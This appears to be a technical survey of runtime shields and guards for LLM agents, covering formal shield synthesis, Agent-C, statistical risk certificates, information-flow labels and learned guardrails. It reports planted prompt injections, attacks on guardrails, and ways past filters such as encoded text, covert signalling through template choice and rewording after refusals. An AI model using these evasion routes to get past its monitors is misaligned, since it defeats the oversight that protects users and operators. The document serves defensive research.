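In a game that ignores amounts, buying the accessory first counts as safe because the tool for buying the license remains available afterward. The argument check also allows the purchase, since 30 is within the budget. MENTOR would run it and remind the agent about the license. But the license costs more than the remaining 70, so the argument check blocks it, and the solver can't suggest a lower amount because the price is fixed. The agent cannot finish because buying the license is still an open duty.

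A game that tracks the money avoids this:

| Spent | License | Can the assistant still finish properly? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not bought | yes, by buying the license next |
| 30 | not bought | no |
| 80 | bought | yes, by calling done |

A shield computed from this game would forbid the accessory from the start.

This failure is an inference from how MENTOR works, and Anand and colleagues do not report one. In their MANTRA experiments, MENTOR stopped blocking `done` after 25 calls, so an agent at this dead end could eventually have ended the run without the license.

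In this example, the assistant never exceeds its budget, but it loses the ability to fulfill its duty. The fallback condition fails because the abstract game still offers the license purchase when no real call can carry it out. If the rules contained only prohibitions and the environment could not break them by itself, the assistant could always stop, and checking arguments at the last moment would be enough.

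MENTOR's rule language can prevent this dead end. Its propositions can test arguments and earlier results, so a rule could forbid any optional purchase that would leave less than 80 until the assistant has bought the license. But somebody would have to notice the conflict and write that rule, and finding such conflicts is one of the main reasons to synthesize a shield.

A game that includes a proposition such as "this purchase fits the budget" also needs the arithmetic that connects one purchase to the next. In the temporal formulas, the proposition is just a variable that can be true or false at any step, so the formulas don't imply that buying the accessory makes it false for the license.

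If there are only a few known prices, a designer can put that arithmetic into the game by storing the remaining budget in steps of 10, which takes only eleven values. For more varied arguments, a solver could search for a way to finish. This might require world models like those in MANTRA, where a formula for each tool relates the state before the call, the arguments and the state after it, and the solver checks runs of up to 16 calls. With a suitable model of the budget, the solver could show that no such run finishes properly after the accessory purchase.

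Anand and colleagues built these models to validate test cases, not to shield agents. They limited runs to 16 calls partly because solving time rises sharply with their length, especially when the solver has to prove that no suitable run exists. A shield would need such a proof every time it blocked a call for leading to a dead end.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls while the model is generating them. Agent-C includes arguments when it looks ahead, but it does not solve a game. One of its rules allows the agent to open a customer's order only if an earlier lookup showed that the order belongs to that customer.

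Agent-C translates its rules into a first-order formula Ψ. When the model has written a call c, a solver tests whether

⟦τ, c⟧ ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, where ⟦τ, c⟧ describes the run so far followed by the new call. If it is, at least one way of completing the run obeys the rules, and the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and has the model try again. Commercial models do not give access to all token probabilities, so with them it has to request a new reply. It also rejects a call if the solver reaches no answer, which is an error in the safe direction.

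Kamath and colleagues call a run compliant if some completion of it satisfies the rules. They prove that a compliant run stays compliant after any call Agent-C returns, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. The guarantee assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

The second theorem does not cover runs that end with an error. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, but the agent opens a file and then stops making calls. Agent-C records an error ending, but the file stays open. MENTOR would instead refuse `done` and remind the agent to close the file.

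Agent-C could catch the budget problem if its rules required a license purchase of 80 and forbade any two purchases that together exceed 100. When the model proposed the accessory, the solver would find no compliant completion. But each of these rules compares at most two calls, so they cannot add up a longer list of purchases. A rule could instead read the remaining balance from the database. The solver has no model of how a purchase changes that balance, however, so it could assume that enough money will be there when the license is due, and allow the accessory. (Like the dead end in MENTOR, this is an inference from the design.)

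The solver can also assume favorable results from future calls. Suppose the assistant must book any hotel for which it has paid a deposit, but may book only after a lookup reports a free room. Agent-C would let it pay the deposit before the lookup, because the lookup might report a free room. If the hotel is full, the assistant cannot make the required booking. A shield synthesized against every possible result would require the lookup first.

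Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. "Completed" in the table means that the agent did the task without breaking a rule:

| Agent and domain | Runs that followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
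| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |

The completion rates are more informative than the perfect compliance, which one would expect from a system that enforces the policies being tested. Agent-C usually completed more tasks than the other guards, but with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed 39 percent and Agent-C 36 percent. In 17 additional retail tasks with a malicious user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted 29 percent of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a guard.

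Agent-C also did better when it could discard part of a call instead of requesting a whole new reply. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of retail tasks it completed from 37 to 42 percent.

### Checking the whole plan

Another way to handle duties is to have the agent commit to a plan before it acts. *Soteria* (2026) checks that every required follow-up call occurs on every successful path through the plan. One of its rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Unlike a gate that checks one call at a time, a plan check can reject the write if the plan doesn't include a later read. In the budget example, a plan that listed both purchases with their prices would reveal the conflict before the assistant spent anything.

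On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, Soteria completed between 9.3 and 18.6 percent of tasks with four models, without breaking any rules. The strongest unguarded agent completed 30.2 percent, but only 11.6 percent without breaking a rule. Planning takes more computation in conversations, because Soteria has to produce a new plan each time the user replies.

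## Bounding risk from logs of abstract states

A shield synthesized against every possible result forbids any step that could lead to harm, however unlikely. Suppose the company's help desk forwards each message to a random staff member, and a few of the staff may be outside contractors. Under rule A, the shield would have to block every message to the help desk after a private read. The company might prefer a risk budget, such as at most a 5 percent chance per session that private data reaches an outsider. It would then need evidence that the assistant stays within that budget.

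In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei compute an upper bound on such a risk from an agent's logs. The bound covers sessions with a limited number of calls. It holds for any model, as long as every call passes through the shield.

### The agent loop as a Markov chain

A language model can base its next call on the whole transcript, which has no fixed length. Baheri and Wei reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as "the agent holds write permission". Ten facts give at most 1,024 abstract states. They also group the calls into a finite list of types, including HALT. Each logged step is then a state s, an action a and the next state s′. A pair (s, a) is called a row because the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of its possible next states form one row of a table.

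The table describes a finite Markov chain controlled by the agent if four assumptions hold:

1. Abstract Markov property: the current facts and the action determine the probabilities of the next facts. The rest of the transcript may affect which action the model chooses, but not what happens after it.
2. Irreversibility: once a state records harm, it stays that way.
3. Safe stop: HALT is always available and ends the session safely if no harm has occurred yet.
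4. Controller independence: the probabilities do not depend on which model chose the action.

The first assumption is stronger than the coverage condition for logical shields. If a result depends on something the abstract state omits, a finite game can include both possible results and remain sound. A Markov chain, however, must assign each result a single probability, which is wrong if the true probability varies with the omitted history.

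Any dependence left out of the action must therefore appear in the state, as with rule B's running totals. But some information can only go into the action. Suppose one letter covers messages to the help desk and to a second forwarding address that reaches many more contractors. Logs from a model that always wrote to the help desk would understate the risk from a model that usually writes to the other address. The state cannot correct this, because the model picks the address when it makes the call.

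The method also assumes that the recorded facts are correct. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the risk when the predicates may be wrong.

### The worst case that the logs allow

If the probabilities were known, the highest possible risk would follow from a short recursion. Let V₀(s) be 1 if state s records harm and 0 otherwise. For every state without harm,

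V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. V_k(s) is the highest probability of harm within k steps. A model with a long memory or random choices cannot exceed it, because the recursion already picks the most dangerous permitted action in every state.

The real probabilities are unknown. A plug-in estimate uses the observed frequencies as if they were exact. Baheri and Wei instead consider every distribution that the data cannot rule out:

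1. Before looking at the logs, the engineer sets a number of observations n₀ for each row and lists the next states that are possible.
2. The method uses the first n₀ observations of each row and discards the rest. Earlier results influence how often an agent returns to a row, so a bound for a fixed sample size would not be valid for whatever number of visits the logs happen to contain.
3. It considers every distribution over the listed states whose distance from the observed frequencies is at most β. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.
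4. If a row has fewer than n₀ observations, the method considers every distribution over the listed states.

The radius is

β = √( (2 / n₀) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / δ ) ),

where m is the number of listed next states, R is the number of rows with more than one possible result, and δ is the accepted probability that the logs are misleading. The recursion then runs as before, but with the most dangerous distribution for each row. That distribution moves up to β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most harmful ones.

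With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the final number bounds the risk for every controller behind the shield. A company can therefore replace its model without recomputing the bound, as long as the tools, permissions and environment stay the same.

For the help desk, suppose the logs contain 1,000 messages sent after a private read, and none reached a contractor. With ten uncertain rows and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.11, so in the worst case each message has a 5.5 percent chance of causing a leak. Even one message would exceed the company's 5 percent budget. Permitting one message would require about 1,200 observations without a leak, and permitting ten in the same session would require about 114,000.

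The logs supply only the frequencies of results, so the engineer must list which results are possible. If the list omits a result that can occur, the guarantee fails. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who also build shields from estimated probabilities, point out that counts alone cannot prove a transition impossible. They assume either that the possible transitions are known or that every possible transition has a minimum probability, so that enough observations would reveal it.

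To find a shield within the budget, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every action, then forbid one action in one state at a time. They prefer removals that reduce the risk a lot and that a competent agent would rarely miss, and they try to keep the task's goal reachable. The search always succeeds because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk, but the resulting shield may be stricter than necessary. They can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it, because the confidence sets hold for all shields at once.

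### A grid with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities in the first experiments, so they could compare the bound with the actual risk. An agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid with a harmful block of nine cells in the middle. Each move went astray with probability 0.16, and a session lasted at most 16 steps. Without a shield, the worst controller almost always reached the harmful block.

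A shield built from 12,000 logged sessions had a risk budget of 10 percent and a certified risk of 7.2 percent. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9 percent, and an adversary that knew the best attack caused harm in 1.0 percent of 40,000 sessions. When Baheri and Wei repeated the construction with 100 independent sets of logs, the true risk stayed below both the certified risk and the budget every time.

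Because of the safety margin, the shield forbade about half of all state–action pairs. It would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used the observations it discarded. The certified risk of this same shield fell from 18.9 percent with 3,000 sessions of data to 2.3 percent with 120,000.

### Hazards missing from the logs

The second environment was a simulated file system. Four facts recorded whether the agent was in a protected directory, held write permission, had obtained confirmation, and had issued a destructive call. The agent's task was to change a production file after getting confirmation. It could cause harm either by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message.

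The logs came from 4,000 sessions of a competent scripted agent that never took either route. Baheri and Wei built five shields from them, for sessions of up to ten calls and a risk budget of 5 percent:

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certificate for the scripted agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
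| Block pairs seen fewer than ten times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The scripted agent completed 99 percent of its tasks under all five shields, so a test with that agent alone would not have exposed the two unsafe ones. The plug-in estimate gave the hazards zero probability because they had never occurred in the logs. The method with confidence sets treated the unobserved calls as maximally uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm. It could do so because the engineer had listed the harm as a possible result.

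Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a similar weakness of plug-in estimates in video streaming, a grid world and variants of Pac-Man. With small and medium samples, shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level, while shields based on confidence sets met it. Because confidence sets are cautious, no robust shield could be built for some tasks when there were too few samples.

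### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then applied the shield built from the scripted agent's logs to language models. They tested the scripted agent and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each model with and without randomness in its choices. Each controller ran 150 sessions, and in 39 of these the first file it read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

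Without the shield, the share of unsafe sessions ranged from 0 to 84.7 percent, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 sessions was unsafe. At 95 percent confidence, each controller's unsafe rate with the shield is below 2 percent, and the average across controllers is below 0.29 percent.

The shield's effect on task success varied by model. Without the shield, the 7B model run without randomness followed 31 of the 39 planted instructions. The shield blocked the deletion in all 39 attacked sessions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 percent. The 3B model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent, because it tended to ask for permissions too early but went back for confirmation after a refusal. The 1.5B model run without randomness always began with the forbidden permission change and never completed the task.

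These tests support the claim that one shield can serve different models, but the abstraction was easy. The models replied with only a single tool name, so no labeler had to sort open-ended argument values into letters. The models were also small, and the environment was built to fit the four facts.

### Testing the chosen facts

If the abstract Markov property fails, the certificate can be badly wrong even with plenty of data. Suppose the state records only whether the assistant has paid Bob and whether rule B is broken. The logs contain 10,000 sessions in which the assistant sent Bob 40 twice, and none in which it did so three times. The second and third transfers belong to the same row because the assistant has already paid Bob before each one. With the same ten uncertain rows and δ = 0.05, the method would put the risk of three transfers at about 3.4 percent, although the third transfer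 always breaks the cap. The confidence sets protect against rows missing from the logs, but this row is well covered, and the logs lack only sessions with a third transfer.

A designer can look for such gaps by testing whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state and action are known. Baheri and Wei ran this test on every row with enough data and found no dependence in any of the grid's 160 testable rows or the file system's 15. When they deleted the fact that records confirmation, the test detected the gap, showing dependence on history in 4 of the 7 rows that remained testable.

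A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the test can examine only the rows that the logs cover and only the part of the history that it includes. In the example with Bob, no test of the logs could reveal that the state lacks a running total. Including more history may not help, because it divides the data into smaller groups. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the test, it detected dependence in only 2 of the 7 rows with the deleted fact, and the grid had no testable rows left.

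Whether logs reveal a violation of the Markov assumption also depends on the test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) simulated runs in which the next step depended on the last two states. A test that compared how long successful runs took rejected the Markov model in none of 15 data sets, while a test that compared models with one and two steps of memory rejected it in all 15. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general test that does not assume a particular form for the data's distribution, but its result still depends on what the data contain. Passing a test on logs therefore never proves that a set of facts is adequate, although failing one can rule it out.

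If the designer adds a fact to the abstraction because of a test, the new abstraction depends on the logs used for that test. The certificate should then come from separate logs, because the proof assumes that the abstraction was chosen in advance.

### The surcharge for an imperfect abstraction

Small violations of the Markov property need not make the certificate useless. Suppose that for any two histories with the same abstract state, the distributions of the next state after the same action differ by at most η, using the same distance as before. Baheri and Wei prove that enlarging every radius by η restores the guarantee and raises the bound by at most

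Tη / 2,

where T is the maximum number of steps. Each step can shift at most η/2 of the probability toward harm, and these shifts add up over the session.

For T = 10 and η = 0.02, the surcharge is ten percentage points. That is twice the 5 percent risk budget in the file-system experiment, although history changes the probability of any result by at most one percentage point at this η. Staying within that budget would require η to be at most 0.01, even if the original bound were zero.

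Such a small η is hard to establish from logs. In the file system with all four facts, the largest difference the test measured was 0.08, less than the 0.20 that chance could plausibly produce. Using 0.08 as η would add 40 percentage points to the bound, but the true η could be zero, or it could be larger than 0.08 for a history that the test did not examine. The designer therefore has to justify η from knowledge of the tools and can use the logs only as a check.

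The formula gives the most that enlarging the radii can add to the bound, and the actual increase can be smaller. If none of the listed results of the permitted calls can ever lead to harm, enlarging the radii leaves the bound at zero. The shield then relies on the same kind of argument as a logical shield.

### Predicting what one agent will do

Engineers can also use logs to predict the behavior of a particular agent. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposed learning a probabilistic model of an agent while it runs, then using a program called a model checker to compute the probability of specified events in that model. The engineer had to choose the abstract states by hand.

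*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) automates that choice with a decision tree, which selects the tests on logged variables, such as whether the agent has written any files, that best predict which tool the agent will call next. This requires no labels for success or failure, but a shield needs facts that predict the consequences of a call, and the tree might omit a fact that affects only those consequences. The prototype also uses plain frequencies and treats unobserved transitions as absent, which suits the detection of unusual behavior but repeats the weakness of the plug-in shield. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered runs of a file-handling agent, it detected runs of unusual length and unusual mixtures of reads and writes, though with many false alarms for the latter. The prototype did not yet implement the planned step to refine the states after such errors.

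A designer can instead take the facts from the safety rule. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, three facts are enough: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The monitor counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs and builds a Markov chain from the frequencies. During a new run, a model checker uses the current state to compute the probability that the robot will obey the rule. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

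This chain has no separate actions, so its transition probabilities include how the agent tends to choose actions. The prediction can therefore become wrong when the company changes the model or an attacker changes the agent's behavior. The bound by Baheri and Wei avoids this by assuming the most dangerous permitted choice at every step, which also makes it looser for a well-behaved agent.

With GPT-4o mini controlling a simulated household robot, such a monitor gave these results:

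| Response to a predicted risk | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

At the same threshold, issuing warnings preserved far more of the robot's usefulness than stopping it, but left more unsafe runs. The monitor learned each chain from only 30 runs. A formal guarantee on the estimated probabilities would have required 530 to about 100,000 runs, depending on the task, and would still have assumed that the chosen facts make the process Markov.

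In a driving simulator, the same method predicted violations in all seven test scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in a separate set of safe runs. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but it also flagged every safe scenario.

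## Free text as an action

A program can easily check facts such as whether a stove is on or whether an agent holds write permission, but rule C depends on whether an email contains personal data, which is much harder to check.

What a shield has to do with a text depends on where the text goes:

- An argument of a tool, such as the body of an email, takes effect when the tool runs. The shield can check it with the rest of the call.
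- A message to a person, such as a reply in a customer-service chat, takes effect when the person reads it. It may involve no tool call, so a shield that checks only tool calls, as MENTOR does, would miss it.
- Reasoning that the model writes before it acts has no outside effect until a call or a message follows, and the shield checks those anyway. Reasoning therefore needs no letter, unless the application shows it to a customer or passes it to another agent.

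Zhang and colleagues define free text as output that does not directly alter the external state. This definition is too narrow for a shield, because a reply changes what a customer knows and expects. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also treats replies to the user as harmless by default, though its system can check them if necessary. The default is reasonable when the user is an employee who is allowed to read everything the assistant can read. In customer service, however, the user is an outsider, so every reply needs the same letter as an email to an outsider.

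### The argument against finite classes of meaning

Rule C needs only two letters, but somebody has to write the program that assigns them. A general argument holds that no program can sort texts into finitely many classes of meaning in a way that is both sound and useful, where "useful" means that the shield still permits most ordinary work. It has four premises:

1. The harm that a text does depends on its reader and on earlier messages.
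2. One meaning has unboundedly many wordings.
3. Texts that are harmless one by one can do harm together.
4. No algorithm can determine in general what a text does, because it may contain programs or encoded content.

To test them, suppose the office assistant also answers customers, and a new rule forbids it to promise a refund without a manager's approval.

The reply "Yes" is a promise after "So I'll get my money back?" and harmless after "Are you open on Monday?", so a map based on the reply alone cannot be exact. The letter can include the recipient, and the state can record that a question about a refund is open. But the shield cannot record what the reader knows from elsewhere. For example, "The engineer who joined in March is on sick leave" identifies a person only to readers who know the team. To be sound, a map must classify each message as the best-informed reader would understand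 it, which makes the map stricter.

The number of possible wordings is a weaker objection, because one letter can cover infinitely many actions, as it does for the paths under /private. Wordings cause trouble only when no simple pattern captures them, and some rules depend only on such a pattern. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a finite automaton can check a text for any regular language of banned phrasings in a single pass. A shield can likewise exactly enforce a rule that every outside email must end with a fixed notice.

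Outputs that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a filter that judges each output separately cannot stop a user from collecting permitted pieces in separate conversations and combining them. They add that the user must know how to combine the pieces, which limits the danger in practice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a related weakness in models. It tested 15 models on harmful requests that the models had to piece together from parts, and found safety failures in all seven categories of harm.

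For a shield, such parts resemble the transfers under rule B. Suppose one email tells a client that employee 17 was ill in May, and another tells the same client that employee 17 is Carol. A shield can block the second email if its state records the first. But the state must then record what every recipient has learned, and the shield fails if two clients compare their emails.

### What undecidability rules out

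Glukhov and colleagues base the premise about programs on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. If a model's output may contain programs and the rule depends on what those programs do, no filter can classify all of them correctly.

Amer and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. When no such algorithm exists, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts, because adding a list of corrections would make a guard with finitely many errors exact. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must then also block infinitely many permitted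 ones.

A sound guard may still be useful, because the permitted texts it blocks may be ones that the assistant would almost never write. For any probability distribution over outputs and any tolerance δ > 0, Amer and colleagues show that some sound guard blocks a permitted text with probability below δ. The guard passes the permitted members of a large finite set of texts and blocks everything else. An attacker who pushes the model toward unusual texts can cause more refusals but no violations. But building the guard requires determining which members of the set are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm can do this for every finite set.

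Restrictions can also make the problem decidable:

- With a limit on length, only finitely many texts are possible, so an exact guard exists. For an undecidable rule, though, no general algorithm can construct the guard from the limit.
- If every program in the output halts within a number of steps that one can compute from its text, a filter can run the program and observe what it does.
- If the harm lies in a later action, a monitor that observes the action and can stop it does not have to judge the text at all.

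The last of these works for the refund rule. The company can make a tool, issue_refund(order), the only way to pay refunds and let the shield control it. An unauthorized promise may still mislead the customer, but it does not issue a refund. Rule C has no later step to control, because delivering the email is itself the violation.

Limiting the length of text is less effective when the text can be encoded. Glukhov and colleagues consider a reader who may know a reversible code that the filter does not, and a model that can apply the code on request. Any short text could then be the coded version of a forbidden one, so the filter must block everything or nothing. Amer and colleagues explain that this is compatible with their own result because they assume a fixed set of forbidden texts, while for Glukhov and colleagues the set depends on what the reader can decode.

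Even a filter that exists in principle may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some models give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even one that runs longer than the model. The paper constructs these models for the proof, so a filter for an ordinary model may still work. The theory also establishes little about human readers. Amer and colleagues' theorem about harmful messages assumes a reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

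### Templates

A company can restrict the assistant to a finite set of templates that people have vetted. Glukhov and colleagues describe such a set, including a meeting request with blanks for the sender, date, time and topic. Each template can have its own letter in the shield's alphabet. Under the refund rule, the shield could always permit "A colleague will review your request", but permit the template that grants a refund only after a manager approves the refund.

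Each gap in a template needs its own argument classes. A date is easy to check, but a gap for a free-text topic has the same problem as the original free text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that templates forbid many safe texts. The choice of template also carries information. If two templates are available, each message can convey one bit to a reader who knows the code, so a long enough series can convey any text.

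### Labels that ignore the content

If an assistant encodes a salary before sending it, the salary still comes from the payroll file. A shield can therefore ignore what a message says and label it by its recipient, channel, length and the origin of the data the assistant has read.

For rule C, the simplest version reuses the shield for rule A, with "private" extended to every source that may contain personal data:

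| Email to an outsider | Complies with rule C? | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| sales totals, before the assistant reads any personal data | yes | permits |
| an employee's home address, after it reads the staff list | no | blocks |
| "We are closed on Monday", after it reads the staff list | yes | blocks |
| an actor's birthday that the model knows from its training | no | permits |

The birthday gets through because the shield tracks only what the assistant reads during the session. If an employee types a colleague's phone number into a request, that number would get through too, unless the shield labels the user's messages. So the abstraction is sound for a narrower rule, under which no personal data from labeled sources may reach an outsider.

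Costa and colleagues use finer labels, which list the people who may read each piece of data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. The assistant may send a message only if everyone who can read the channel, such as the members of a group chat, is on the message's list. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this policy "permitted flow".

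Suppose that staff may read all customer records and each customer may read only their own:

| Customer records read so far | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|
| none | anyone |
| Ann's | staff and Ann |
| Ann's and Bob's | staff |

This policy is often closer to what a company wants than rule C, which, taken literally, forbids even "Dear Ann" in an email to Ann. There can be any number of customers, but a register automaton needs only one register for this policy. The automaton stores the first customer whose record the assistant reads, and moves to a staff-only state when the assistant reads a different customer's record.

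The labels control direct flows of data, but someone who sees which calls the assistant makes, or when, may still learn something about the confidential data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially forbid every publicly visible call after the assistant reads confidential data.

The FIDES system reduces the number of blocked messages by hiding data from the model. If a tool's result would tighten the label on the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The assistant can then forward a salary file to the finance director without reading it and still write to clients afterward. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more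 when both used OpenAI's o1.

When the model needs a fact from the hidden data, FIDES can query a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label then includes the format, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit while free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore allow short answers where it would block free text. Many short answers together can still reveal a lot, so a shield would have to count them. For rule C, even one bit may be too much if the question is whether Carol has diabetes.

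Labels based on origin tend to spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this "label creep" by simulating teams of agents, without running any language models. An agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label permanently and passed it on with everything it sent. The label spread less in teams with direct links between agents, because sensitive data passed through fewer intermediaries. With five agents and a task of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented label creep entirely. Larger teams spread the label less, but the number of links to monitor could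 grow with the square of the team's size.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, which Zhou and Zhang describe as releasing restricted data when the policy authorizes it. In the office, an employee could approve a particular email, or the application could fill a vetted template with approved fields. A learned classifier could also decide whether to release the data, but the shield would inherit its errors.

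### Steering the text as the model writes it

Other researchers treat the production of text as a control problem, in which each output moves a system closer to danger or further away from it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define danger by outcomes, such as a collision or an exceeded budget, so nobody has to classify the text. Let ℓ(s) be the distance of a world state s from failure, with negative values for failure itself. The value of a situation is then

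V = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ).

If V is at least 0, some way of acting avoids failure, so the situations with V ≥ 0 are a numerical counterpart of the winning region. The guardrail ReGuard learns an estimate of V in a simulator, using only text descriptions of the world. When the estimate indicates that the agent's output would lead to failure, ReGuard replaces that output with one from a fallback policy learned at the same time.

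When ReGuard steered a simulated car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 85.2 percent for a version with access to the car's true position. In a shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items from a cart before checkout. ReGuard got the total under $50 for seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

In a further test, ReGuard could act only by giving advice in free text to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The share of trips that reached the goal safely rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. With a driver who ignored advice unless it sounded urgent, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct direction in advance, so it only had to find words that the driver would follow. Its messages affected the trip only through the driver, so their effect depended on how that driver responded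 to advice.

These results do not include a proof that the trained guardrail is safe. The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably. For rule C, the simulator would have to recognize personal data in an email, which is the problem the shield already had.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, intervene inside the model. After each token, the model has a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that it uses to choose the next token. Tran and colleagues train small neural networks on safe and unsafe responses to compute a score b(h), which should be at least 0 when the response is safe. If the score signals danger, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the hidden state's movement u that satisfies

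∇b(h) · u + α·b(h) ≥ 0.

A positive score may then fall toward zero only gradually, and a negative score must rise. α sets the strength of the correction.

Using 14 such scores for different kinds of harm cut the small model Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful responses from 22.77 to 0.86 percent. In a separate test, the defense reduced the success rate of attacks designed to defeat it from 62 to 24.8 percent. A much stronger correction lowered this to 2.7 percent but raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 29 to 77 percent. Even the weaker correction roughly halved the model's accuracy on a set of math problems, although three other models lost little or no accuracy.

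Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the condition on the scores, using a local approximation of how the hidden state moves. They state that the guarantee depends on the learned scores and gives no worst-case assurance about the text. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger property: a toxicity score stays a fixed distance below its limit. Their proof applies to an idealized model that changes continuously, but a real language model computes in discrete steps. In 150 simulated runs with a two-token model, the score never crossed the limit, but it came closer than the fixed distance in 1.3 percent of runs, possibly because the program made corrections at intervals. In both methods, a harmful text that the score rates as safe gets through without violating the guarantee.

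## Learned classifiers as labeling functions

Nobody has an exact program for detecting personal data, so a company that wants to enforce rule C as written will probably have a learned model read each email and assign its letter. The shield's proof then covers only the letters the model assigns. It guarantees that no email labeled "personal data to an outsider" leaves the company, but an email that does send personal data to an outsider can still go out if the model mislabels it.

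Mislabeling an email causes at most one leak, but mislabeling a private file can leave rule A's record "clean" for the rest of the session.

### How misses add up

Ray models a fallible labeler as a judge that gives each proposed action a risk score. A gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violating actions that the gate lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks.

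If a session contains n violating actions and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − μ)^n,

where μ is the miss rate. With a miss rate of 5 percent and 20 violating actions, this is about 64 percent. To keep it at 5 percent, the miss rate would have to be about 0.26 percent. The total is lower when violations are rare. If each of 20 actions has only a one-in-ten chance of being a violation, a miss rate of 5 percent leads to a violation in about 9.5 percent of sessions.

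Twenty violating attempts in one session are plausible, because a language agent can try again after a refusal. Suppose the model tries to email an employee's address to a client and rewrites the email each time the gate blocks it. Each new wording is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since similar emails tend to get similar scores, but varying the wording brings them closer to independence. Limiting retries reduces the risk. If the session ends at the fourth refusal in a row, as in the experiments by Baheri and Wei, the formula gives about 19 percent.

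A miss rate of 0.26 percent is also hard to establish. To show it with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need to run the classifier on about 1,170 independent examples of violations and see no misses.

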